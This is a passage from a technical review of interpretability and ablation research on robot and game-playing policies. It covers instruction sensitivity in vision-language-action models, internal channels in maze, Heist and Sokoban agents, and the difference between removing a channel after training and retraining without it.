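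### Does the instruction control the movement?

A robot that does what its instruction says may still be responding mainly to what it sees. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) looked for the influence of language inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions by replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with broader terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the instruction.

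They then used activation patching to restore the original activity in one layer at a time and measured how the model's error changed. This takes a separate run for every layer, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in a layer's activity by the gradient of the error.

By these estimates, reversing a direction had the largest effect in the early layers of both models, and deleting the instruction also had a strong one. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T, it had about as much effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the model identified the object mainly from the images. GR00T was more sensitive to changes in nouns, and π0.5 to changes in verbs.

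The findings for GR00T are better supported than those for π0.5. The estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects of activation patching in GR00T, but 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. The comparison between nouns and verbs in π0.5 relies on the estimates, so it needs confirmation by activation patching.

Wulff and Cangelosi measured error against the original demonstration even when they reversed the instruction. If "left" becomes "right", a model that correctly turns right scores worse than one that ignores the change. Their results therefore show that language influences the action, but not whether the model interprets it correctly. The study was open-loop, so it also can't show whether a robot would complete a different task.

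Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested more directly whether a policy follows instructions. They trained a policy on short movements, each in a single direction, such as lowering an object or moving it to the left. They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed. For 100 cases per condition, they checked whether the predicted movement ended on the side that the instruction specified. They also measured how well its direction matched the demonstrated one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

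| Image | Share on the correct side | Match in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Originally paired with the instruction | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Removed | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Same scene, but not paired with the instruction | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 0.35 | 0.03 |

With the original image, the policy seems to follow instructions almost perfectly. With an image from the opposite movement, it goes in the instructed direction only 35 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The image can therefore override the instruction, as well as help the policy carry it out. Removing the image gives weaker evidence, because a missing image may be unlike the policy's training data, whereas the image from the opposite movement was an ordinary training image.

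Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. A demonstration may contain hundreds of different images but only one instruction, and the images often indicate the right action by themselves, so training does little to make the policy use the words. This explanation also fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose policy needed the instruction most on the Goal suite, where the starting image could not reveal the task. But Lin and colleagues tested only one policy, with narrow training and in open loop, so larger models may be less likely to follow an image that conflicts with the instruction.

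### Training policies to use more of their inputs

To remedy this, Lin and colleagues began training without images. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short movements, labelled each with a simple instruction, and trained the policy to predict the movement from the instruction and the robot's state. Mixing this with ordinary training before the final training on each benchmark raised success by 17.8 percentage points on MetaWorld (another simulated benchmark), 3.4 points on LIBERO and 45.0 points on real robot tasks, compared with no such preparation. Higher success alone does not show that the words now control the movement, because the policy would still have to pass the test with conflicting images.

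Other remedies prepare a policy for missing inputs. Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 with one camera black in 20 per cent of samples. On the Spatial suite, this raised success with a black scene image from 22.0 to 94.7 per cent. Success also rose with frozen images, which the policy had not seen in training, from 2.7 to 53.0 per cent for the scene camera and from 0 to 30.0 per cent for the wrist camera. In the policy without state, however, training with a black wrist image raised unwanted contact from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent of steps when that camera froze, although it reduced excessive joint speeds.

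They also tried a remedy that needs no retraining, replacing the features of the faulty image with their average over normal training images. With a black scene image, this raised π0.5's success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 per cent, although the average contains no information about the current scene. Much of the original loss must therefore have come from how the policy reacted to a black image. However, replacement also raised the share of episodes in which the robot displaced other objects from 6.7 to 13.3 per cent, and it lowered GR00T's success rate with a black scene image.

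Modality dropout is a more general form of blackout training, in which the training algorithm removes a whole kind of input at random. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, adapted it to remove whichever input the policy currently relies on most. They estimated reliance from the share *p*ₘ of the action expert's attention (the weights with which it draws on each input) that goes to vision, language or state, where state here means the motor currents. In the middle of training, the algorithm removed the input with the largest share from up to 60 per cent of samples. The training loss also rewarded an even distribution:

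loss = task loss − 0.001 × *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ₘ log *p*ₘ

*H* is 1.10 when all three inputs have equal shares, but about 0.23 when one has 95 per cent and the other two split the rest.

The policies controlled a real two-armed robot in six tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a zip, with five trials per task. In the condition with vision loss, each new chunk of actions had a 10 per cent chance of being computed without any camera images.

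| Training | Successes with vision intact | Successes with vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Targeted dropout helps a lot overall when vision is lost, but five trials are too few to judge any single task. With targeted dropout, the robot unplugged a cable in three of five trials with vision intact and in all five with vision loss, though losing vision is unlikely to have made the task easier. Targeted dropout may also reduce precision. The robot never closed the zip after it, while the ordinary policy did so three times with vision intact.

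The comparison with random dropout doesn't show that choosing the target helped, because Shikada and colleagues also left out the reward for even attention in that condition. That reward had already balanced the three attention shares at 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34 before any dropout began, and the shares were the same at the end of training. Balanced attention may not be the cause of the robustness either. When Suh and colleagues adjusted the attention of an ordinary π0.5 to match that of a policy with blackout training, success with a black scene image rose only from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent, compared with 94.7 per cent for the policy with blackout training.

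## Do channels inside the network specialise as well?

A robot policy turns its camera images, instructions and joint readings into many internal channels, which may also specialise. Researchers have made the most progress in finding specialised channels in small agents that play maze and puzzle games. Many channels in these agents keep the layout of the screen, so researchers can view them as maps.

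### How an image becomes a stack of maps

Networks that process images usually begin with convolutional layers. Each of these layers has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often three squares by three. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the weight above it, and adds up the results. It then shifts the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The results form a new grid, which is one channel. A layer with 32 filters produces 32 channels, and the next layer applies its own filters to all of them. The value of channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

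*h*ₖ(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*b*ₖ + Σ *w*ₖ(*c*, *i*, *j*) × *g*(*c*, *x* + *i*, *y* + *j*))

Here *g* is the output of the previous layer, and *c* runs over its channels. For a three-by-three filter, *i* and *j* run from −1 to 1. *w*ₖ are the weights, *b*ₖ is a constant, and *f* is a simple function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose a picture of a maze has white corridors, black walls and a piece of yellow cheese. White has the red, green and blue values (1, 1, 1), black has (0, 0, 0) and yellow has (1, 1, 0). A filter that uses only the centre of each patch, with weights of 1 for red, 1 for green and −2 for blue, gives 2 at the cheese and 0 everywhere else. If the cheese moves two squares left, so does the 2. In a fully connected layer, by contrast, every unit has its own weight for every input, so a unit's position in the layer has no particular connection to a position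 in the picture.

### Early ablations of control networks

In the first ablation studies of control networks, researchers removed units by their position in a layer, without first mapping the network, and tried to infer the units' roles from the damage.

In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, researchers trained five networks from scratch to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. They divided a late layer of each network into ten groups of neighbouring units, disabled one group at a time, and recorded how the network's chosen movements changed on 24 images. A clustering algorithm sorted the 50 groups into six types, and each type included groups from at least four of the five networks. The researchers took this as evidence of localised function, like that in the brain.

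The evidence for distinct roles was weak, however. Removing a group shifted the robot's movement in one direction whatever the image showed, so the group may have only added a constant push to one side rather than handling a particular kind of bend. The clusters were also not well separated, scoring 0.309 on a scale where 1 is perfect. No single removal eliminated a movement.

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, compared three simulated tasks. In the first, a cart on a rail had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In the second, a pendulum with no cart had to swing up. In the third, the cart only had to balance a pole that started upright. The networks had 400 units in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second. Meyes and colleagues silenced blocks of neighbouring units, from 5 to 90 per cent of a layer.

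| Task | Damage to first layer | Damage to second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cart, swing up and balance | Performance falls steadily | Performance falls sharply |
| Pendulum, swing up | Performance falls steadily | Little effect up to a third of units |
| Cart, balance only | Generally no effect up to half of units | Performance falls sharply |

They inferred that the first layer represents how to swing up and the second how to control the cart. But each task appears to have had its own trained network, so the last two rows, which look like a double dissociation, compare layers in different agents. One network may have needed most of its first layer and another most of its second, for reasons unrelated to the tasks. A stronger test would use a single network that had learned all three tasks.

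The activity of individual units also gave little sign of separate roles. While the agent balanced the pole on the cart, the first layer switched between two overall states, one for each direction of movement, but the activity of individual units correlated only weakly with the chosen action. Meyes and colleagues concluded that single units contributed as part of larger groups. Some ablations improved performance, which they thought might mean that units had been interfering with each other.

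In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to control two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, and reach a target seen through a camera. Some agents also received joint readings, and some trained with randomly changing colours and textures. They then set each channel in the two convolutional layers to zero, one at a time, and counted how many targets the arm still reached.

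Losing a channel hardly affected the Fetch agents, while the effect on the Jaco agents depended on which channel was lost. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because Jaco's task was harder. Fetch's targets lay on a flat area of 21 by 31 centimetres, and its network chose how far to move the hand in three directions. Jaco's targets could be anywhere in a cube with sides of 40 centimetres, and its network had to set the speeds of six joints. On this account, Fetch's network had spare capacity, so the remaining channels could make up for the missing one.

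This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate difficulty, because the arms also differed in appearance and in how the network controlled them. Dai and colleagues also tested only the best of five agents for each training condition. They removed only one channel at a time, so Fetch's channels may have been redundant or unused.

Their results also show that a channel can matter without having a recognisable role. For one Jaco agent, they generated the picture that would activate each channel most. The picture for one first-layer channel was almost black, so it appeared to be dead, but removing the channel lowered the agent's success rate from 81 to 72 per cent.

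### Channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that moves a mouse through a maze towards cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. During training, the cheese was in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. In test mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 69.1 per cent of the time.

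Mini and colleagues first recorded the network's activity on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activity as the mouse moved, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time. A difference calculated in one maze usually did nothing in another, but it worked if the cheese was in the same place in both, so it seemed to carry information about the cheese's position.

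They then looked at the channels that contributed to the difference. The layer they chose, about halfway through the network, has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 values. Channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese and had no other visible effect in dozens of mazes. They also moved the cheese around in a maze editor and found eleven channels whose pattern of values followed it.

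If these eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, the rest of the maze should not affect what they contribute. To test this, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in all eleven with activity from a different maze. The cheese was in the same place in both mazes in one condition, and in different places in the other. They did the same with eleven channels that did not seem to follow the cheese. The table shows the average change in the agent's action probabilities over 30 mazes.

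| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect of replacing the cheese channels but not the effect of replacing the others, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts that replacing the cheese channels has almost no effect when the cheese is in the same place. But 70 per cent of the effect remained, and this was larger than the effect of replacing the other channels. The cheese channels must therefore carry something else that affects behaviour, or their values must depend on the surrounding walls.

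Alex Turner, one of the researchers, thought the numbers were weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The team noted that they had probably picked channels with a large influence on the actions, which would raise both figures. An average over the whole maze can also hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has to choose a route. The team considered the evidence good overall, mainly because of what they saw in individual mazes.

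In the most striking experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single value in channel 55 to a large positive number, at a place where there was no cheese, and the mouse often went there. This worked reliably when the place was in the top half of the maze, especially the upper right, and less well lower down. The change had little effect in one of three mazes that they had not selected for good results. They did not measure a success rate, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

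The same edit worked about as well in channel 88, but in channel 42 it affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The eleven channels therefore do not all affect the mouse in the same way, even though their maps all track the cheese's position.

Ablation alone would have understated the role of channel 55, as with the two redundant obstacle detectors. Zeroing the channel had only a slight effect, probably because ten other channels still tracked the cheese's position, but putting a false cheese position into it could redirect the mouse.

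Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A reader asked whether the channel might only encode where the cheese is. The team's experiments cannot settle this, because a false position in the channel would redirect the agent under either interpretation.

### The same channels for several targets

The maze contained only one target, the cheese. Other researchers later studied an agent that plays Heist, a game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. If each target had its own channels, as the cheese seemed to, the network should have had one set for each key and another for the gem.

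The researchers recorded the network's activity as the agent walked down a T-shaped maze with each of the four objects in turn at the end. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active for all four objects, and their level of activity indicated which object was the target. As the agent walked, the activity for the different objects rose and fell almost in step, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

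If so, shifting the level should change the target. To test this, the researchers placed the four objects in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks and added the same number to every unit in a layer.

| Layer | Number added | Object most affected | Share of runs in which the agent collected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Fourth | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Fourth | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
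| Second | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |

The agent could still navigate, so the shift had not simply damaged the network. But the researchers found it hard to predict which number would lead to which object, and they were not sure that the shift worked through the network's normal way of choosing a target.

A second experiment stayed closer to the network's normal activity. Strongly negative values marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero once it collected the object there. Over one episode, the average in one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. When the researchers set the values in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent went to the fourth arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. After they shuffled the objects, it still avoided those three arms. The channels seemed to mark places to visit, whatever object was there.

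A channel could look shared because it combines several features, each with its own role. To check this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. If the agent's network had mixed a "blue key" feature and a "red key" feature in one channel, the autoencoder should have been able to separate them. Each autoencoder had four times as many features as its layer had channels, and the agent performed almost exactly as well when the layer's activity passed through the autoencoder. Yet a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on how active the feature was.

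This supports the view that the sharing is real, but most of the edits that redirected the agent used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The autoencoder may also have reproduced the layer so well partly by copying the layer's channels, in which case the two results are not independent.

Some channels near the agent's input were dedicated to particular objects. In the first layer, five channels each identified the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy, five others did so for the red key, and three did so for the gem. The second layer combined these signals. In the later layers, some channels also mattered more than others. Thirteen of 32 channels were enough to keep the agent out of an arm, and leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

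The results come from a master's thesis on one network, mostly at one point in its training. The network had five convolutional layers instead of the maze agent's fifteen, and it trained on an unlimited supply of levels. The two agents may have organised their channels differently because they had different numbers of targets, but the differences in depth and training levels could also explain it.

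### Path channels in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence for dedicated internal channels comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with three convolutional layers and a memory that carries activity from one step to the next. All three layers run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one value for every square of the board.

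Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye. In many of them, high activity on a square meant that a box on that square would later move in a particular direction. In others, it meant the same for the player. They called these path channels because together they trace the agent's planned route.

| Type | What the activity indicates | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future pushes in one direction | 20 |
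| Agent movement | Future steps in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The very next move | 8 |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | No recognisable pattern | 21 |

The first three types make up the 59 path channels. For boxes, three channels represent pushes up, six down, five left and six right. Short-term channels predict roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels predict moves between ten and fifty steps away.

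The network needs both short-term and long-term channels when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will move right from the square and the second will later move down from it. The short-term "right" channel is active at that square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while the long-term "down" channel holds the second push. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the second push passes into the short-term "down" channel.

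### How the filters build a route

Because the path channels are maps, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the planning method directly from the filters that connect them. A simplified version for a single row of squares is

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*) + *a* × *p*(*x* − 1) + *b* × *p*(*x* + 1) + *e*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the activity of a "push right" channel on square *x*, and *p*′(*x*) is its value after the next pass. The weight *a* extends a route to the right, *b* extends it to the left, and *e*(*x*) is the signal from the picture and from channels that mark fixed objects.

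Suppose a box is on square 3 and the target is on square 7. The box has to move right from squares 3, 4, 5 and 6. The picture first activates the channel on squares 3 and 6, giving each a value of 1. With *a* and *b* at 0.5, the next pass gives squares 4 and 5 a value of 0.5 each, which completes the route by extending it forwards from the box and backwards from the target.

The same weights would also extend the route beyond its ends, to squares 2 and 7. In the real network, negative signals near the box and the target cancel this spillover. Walls produce negative signals too, and the filters pass these back along the route just as they pass positive ones. This erases a route that leads into a wall and lets another take its place. Other filters connect channels for different directions, so a route can turn a corner. These filters have smaller weights, so the network tends to continue a route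 straight ahead where it can.

If two routes are equally good, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other until only one remains active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

They also tested whether negative signals erase bad routes. In 512 levels, they found moments when activity on a planned square fell by more than half just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. The second figure may be lower because negative values in short-term channels have other uses, such as suppressing rival routes.

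Their account also explained why the network failed on large boards. It had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on bigger ones its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain its memory by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the network's activity chaotic.

### Removing and editing path channels

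Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan by erasing what selected channels had carried over from earlier steps. They let the channels recalculate their values from the latest picture and the rest of the network, which kept the activity closer to normal than holding them at zero would have.

Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the number of levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the memory of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which caused a drop of 41.3 per cent. The larger number of path channels therefore does not fully explain the difference.

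This shows that the network stores much of its plan in the path channels, but not that the other channels are unimportant. Those include the eight next-action channels, which lose little when the experimenter erases their memory because they can immediately recalculate the next move from the path channels. But editing their current values controls the agent almost completely.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured this control on 10,000 moves. They edited the activity according to a channel's label and counted how often this made the agent take a different action that they had chosen. The next table also includes results for probes trained on the same network in an earlier study.

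| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, averaged over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent direction, through a probe | 20.7% |

The agent channels score lower because they determine the next action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves where the player was pushing one.

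The ablation measured only one ability, solving levels, and the edits measured whether a channel can change a move. Neither directly tests whether removing specialised channels impairs one ability and leaves the others intact. A more direct test would be to remove all the "push right" channels and check whether the agent lost only the ability to plan pushes to the right.

The team also used an automatic method to label the channels in four more networks, trained with different seeds. They found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network, and similar filters for extending routes. The method scored 73.7 per cent against the labels assigned by eye, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly labelled channels. These results are good evidence that the same organisation appears repeatedly in this architecture and this game. The evidence comes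 from the channels' predictions and the filters' weights, because the team did not repeat the ablations on the new networks.

### What probes had already found

Two earlier studies found plans in Sokoban agents of this type without identifying individual channels. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player would step onto it or a box would leave it. Each probe read all 32 channels of a layer at that square. Probes that also read the eight neighbouring squares did little better, so the agent represented its plan for each square mainly at that square.

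To test whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and edited the network's activity to make the agent choose the long one. Edits based on the probes succeeded in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of levels for the player's route, depending on the layer, and in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent for a box's route. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in at most about a third of levels.

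*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used similar probes on much harder levels, in the network where the path channels were later found. The box probe scored 86.4 out of 100 for prediction, and the agent probe scored 72.3. Edits based on the box probe changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent if any alternative direction counted as a success. For the agent probe, the figures were 7.1 and 20.7 per cent.

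Bush and colleagues probably got higher scores for the player's route because their tests were different, as well as their probes. They discouraged the short route throughout an episode, on simple levels designed to have an alternative. The 2024 study changed one decision at a time, so the rest of the plan still conflicted with the change, and it used difficult levels, where an arbitrary change would often be a bad move.

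On the same network, editing the path channels worked better than editing through probes. The advantage was large for the player's own movements (53.2 against 20.7 per cent) but small for boxes (86.3 against 82.5 per cent), where the margins of error overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe gives weight to every channel that helps it predict, including channels that vary with the plan but do not affect what the agent does.

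A probe also cannot show whether channels are dedicated, because it takes a weighted sum of all the channels at a square and could predict "right" equally well from one channel or from a faint pattern across 32. The probe studies established that the agents had plans and used them. Inspecting the channels then showed that, in one of these networks, much of the plan was divided among channels by direction.

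### When a role gets its own channels

Even in the Sokoban agent, a role rarely belongs to one channel. Six channels are for pushing boxes to the right, and 29 of the 59 path channels combine directions. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this duplication helps the network extend routes faster. Information can travel only one square each time it passes through a three-by-three filter, so copies in several layers let a route grow by several squares before each move. They also suggest that the network needs separate channels for the near and distant future. Removing a single "push right" channel might therefore have little effect, as removing a single channel did in the Fetch arm, even though the six channels as a group are dedicated to pushing right.

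The differences between the game-playing agents may depend on whether the network has to keep several alternatives apart at once. In Sokoban, "right" and "down" may both be possible moves from the same square, or the agent may need one now and the other later. A single channel with one value per square would struggle to represent both. In Heist, the targets come in a fixed order and the agent pursues one at a time, so different levels of activity in the same channels can distinguish them. The maze agent had only one object to find, so its cheese channels never had to distinguish between targets.

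This explanation fits the three agents, but it is a conjecture, because they also differ in depth, memory and training. Researchers could test it by training the Heist network on levels where the best order for collecting the keys depends on their positions, so that the network has to compare the keys before choosing one. If the explanation is right, the network's later layers should develop separate channels for each key, and removing the channels for one key should mainly harm the agent's pursuit of that key.

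Spare capacity probably matters too. The Fetch arm and pole-balancing tasks may have been easy enough for the networks to spread roles over many units, so that neither agent needed any particular unit.

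## Does removing a channel after training measure the same thing as training without it?

The experiments on internal channels all used trained networks, because training creates those channels and they can't be left out beforehand. With an input channel, the experimenter can choose between post-training and retrained ablation. Papers often present either result as the importance of the channel, although the two can differ widely.

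### Reliance and added value

Let *J* be an agent's average score. The two designs measure

post-training loss = *J*(agent) − *J*(same agent with the channel removed)

retrained loss = *J*(agent) − *J*(new agent trained without the channel)

The loss from removing a channel after training shows how much this agent relies on it. Retraining without the channel instead gives an estimate of what the channel adds to the best agent anyone could train for the task.

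Suppose another foraging robot finds food in 90 per cent of episodes when both its camera and its smell sensor work. The table gives invented success rates, in per cent, after each kind of ablation.

| Channel removed | Finished robot | New robot trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 40 | 85 |
| Smell | 88 | 30 |

The finished robot steers by sight, so it does badly without its camera. A robot trained without a camera does almost as well as the original, because it learns to zigzag and turn towards the stronger smell instead. The finished robot hardly uses its smell sensor, but a robot trained without one seldom reaches any food in its early episodes, so it gets too little reward to learn what food looks like. Which channel is more important therefore depends on the measure. Post-training loss is 50 points for the camera and 2 for smell, while retrained loss is 5 points for the camera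 and 60 for smell.

The low score of 30 also shows that training failed to find the best strategy. The finished robot succeeds 88 per cent of the time with its smell sensor disconnected, so the best possible robot without smell must score at least 88. With perfect training, the retrained loss could never exceed the post-training loss. If it does, by more than chance would explain, the new agent has not learned the best strategy available to it.

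### A pain signal in simulated workers

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026), a preprint about simulated floor layers whose knees wear out, compares the two designs in the most detail. Nociception is the sensing of damage to the body. Each worker starts at 16 and can work until 65, dividing each year among eight kinds of work. Laying floors on the knees pays best and does the most damage. Knees differ in how well they resist wear, and workers cannot observe this resistance. A career ends when the worker's output falls below half that of a healthy worker.

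The channel is a pain-like signal for each kind of work. It rises with the strain of the work and the damage so far, but is present only while the worker is doing that work. A memory can store the signal for later. Each year, a fixed rule chooses the best-paid mix of work whose expected pain stays below a limit.

Maass ran this rule on the same 2,000 knees with and without the signal and memory. This is close to a post-training ablation because the rule stays the same and cannot learn a substitute, although the rule was never trained. For the retrained ablation, Maass used reinforcement learning to train one set of agents with the signal and another with the signal set to zero throughout.

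| Agent | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Rule, signal without memory | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Rule, signal and memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Best fixed schedule for career length | 61.6 | 35.3 |
| Trained, no signal | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Trained, signal and memory | 59.9 | 32.9 |

With the fixed rule, the signal and memory together extend the average career by 4.4 years. About 69 per cent of workers gain years and none lose any. Most of the gain depends on the memory. Without it, a worker gives up the harmful work when it hurts and goes back when the pain fades, on average 6.6 times in a career, whereas a worker with the memory never goes back.

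With trained agents, the same channel adds only 0.65 years, averaged across 24 pairs of training seeds, and lowers career output by 0.54. Taken alone, this comparison makes the pain signal look nearly useless.

### What a schedule already captures

According to Maass, the gap arises because training teaches an agent about bodies in general. An agent that has practised on thousands of knees can learn that kneeling is harmful and cut down on it from the start, without ever feeling pain. Maass calls this a schedule, meaning a plan that ignores all signals from the individual body.

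Let *N* be the average result of an agent with neither signal nor schedule, *S* the result of the best schedule, and *C* the result of the agent with the channel. The mean gain per body is *G* = *C* − *N*. The share of this gain that the schedule captures is

χ = (*S* − *N*) / *G*

and the value of the channel beyond the schedule is

*V* = *C* − *S* = (*C* − *N*) − (*S* − *N*) = (1 − χ) × *G*

The formula shows how a useful channel can have a small retrained loss. Maass illustrates this with a world without bodies or learning. A life lasts 100 steps. Heavy work yields 1 per step and light work yields 0.75. Heavy work is harmless until a hidden time, after which each step of it uses up one unit of a damage budget of 10. The channel reports when the hidden time has passed.

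If the hidden time is always 50, an agent that only does heavy work earns 60 before its budget runs out. An agent with the channel does heavy work for 60 steps and light work for the other 40, which earns 60 + 30 = 90. A fixed schedule that switches to light work at step 60 also earns 90, so the channel gives no advantage over it. The next table shows the results when the hidden time varies between individuals, spread evenly on either side of 50.

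| Hidden time | Gain per body (*G*) | Share captured by schedule (χ) | Gain beyond schedule (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 30.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 40 to 60 | 28.25 | 97% | 0.81 |
| 30 to 70 | 28.21 | 88% | 3.31 |
| 0 to 100 | 27.67 | 64% | 9.94 |

The channel is worth nearly the same to an uninformed individual in every row. Its value beyond the schedule rises about twelvefold between the second row and the last, because one schedule fits everyone less and less well. Maass calls this the schedule confound. The retrained comparison validly measures *V*, but researchers who report it as the value of the channel may give the impression that they measured *G*.

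### Why the prediction and the measurement differ

For the floor layers, Maass gives χ as 1.40, which means the best schedule gains more than the signal and memory do. The formula gives (1 − 1.40) × 4.4, or about −1.8 years. The rounded ages in the table give slightly different values, −2.0 years and a χ of about 1.45, but the sign is the same.

The value is negative because the 4.4 years come from one particular rule, not from the best possible agent with a pain signal. That rule starts with no information about which work is gentle and has to wear down the knee to find out, whereas Maass had already tuned the schedule on 500 other knees. The best agent with the signal can't do worse than the best agent without it on the same score, because it can always ignore the signal and follow the schedule.

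The trained comparison gave +0.65 years instead of −1.8, mainly because training produced a poor schedule for the agent without the signal. That agent worked until 59.2, 2.4 years short of the best schedule. The trained agent with the signal did 0.3 years better than the fixed rule. Adding these two differences to the −2.0 years in the table gives approximately the observed result (−2.0 + 2.4 + 0.3 = 0.7). The schedule may have been poor partly because the training objective was based on earnings and pain, not career length. But the agent without the signal also earned less than it could have, with an output of 33.4 against 37.0 for a schedule tuned to output.

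So the +0.65 is a difference between two imperfect agents. It doesn't measure what the signal would add to the best possible agent, because even the trained agent with the signal ended its career 1.7 years earlier than a schedule that doesn't use the signal.

The formula also predicted the trained results poorly for a simulated care robot that lifts patients until it loses its certification. It predicted that the signal would add 156 months of service, but the agent trained with the signal lasted 315 months longer than the agent trained without it. The agent trained without the signal again fell short of the best schedule, lasting 86 months compared with 168. The agent trained with it lasted 401 months, compared with 323 for the fixed rule using the signal alone. The formula is exact for the best agents of each kind, but a hand-written rule or a trained agent may not be the best.

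### When no schedule can replace the signal

Maass also simulated a fleet of machines for which general knowledge helps little. Each machine chooses among eight kinds of work that pay about the same. A hidden defect makes one kind dangerous, and which kind varies from machine to machine. After one incident, further incidents become much more likely, and the third ends the machine's service.

An agent cannot learn from practice on other machines which work a particular machine should avoid. The blind schedule that Maass tested did no better than spreading the work evenly, so χ is 0 and the two designs should agree, and they roughly did. On a score that combines earnings and felt damage, the signal and memory added 0.227 with a fixed rule and 0.301 in trained agents.

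With 18 training seeds per version, the typical intact agent lost 15.4 per cent of its machines. Agents trained without the signal lost 55 per cent, and agents trained without the memory lost 53 per cent. Maass had predicted before building this world that both removals would do harm. A second prediction, that the typical intact agent would lose less than 15 per cent, narrowly failed at this setting and clearly failed at the default training setting, where the loss was 38 per cent.

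Maass then repeated the experiment with cross-entropy search, an optimiser that tries many networks and keeps the best instead of following gradients. Removing the signal still caused harm, with 61 per cent of machines lost, but removing the memory no longer did. Agents trained without the memory lost no machines, the same as the intact agents.

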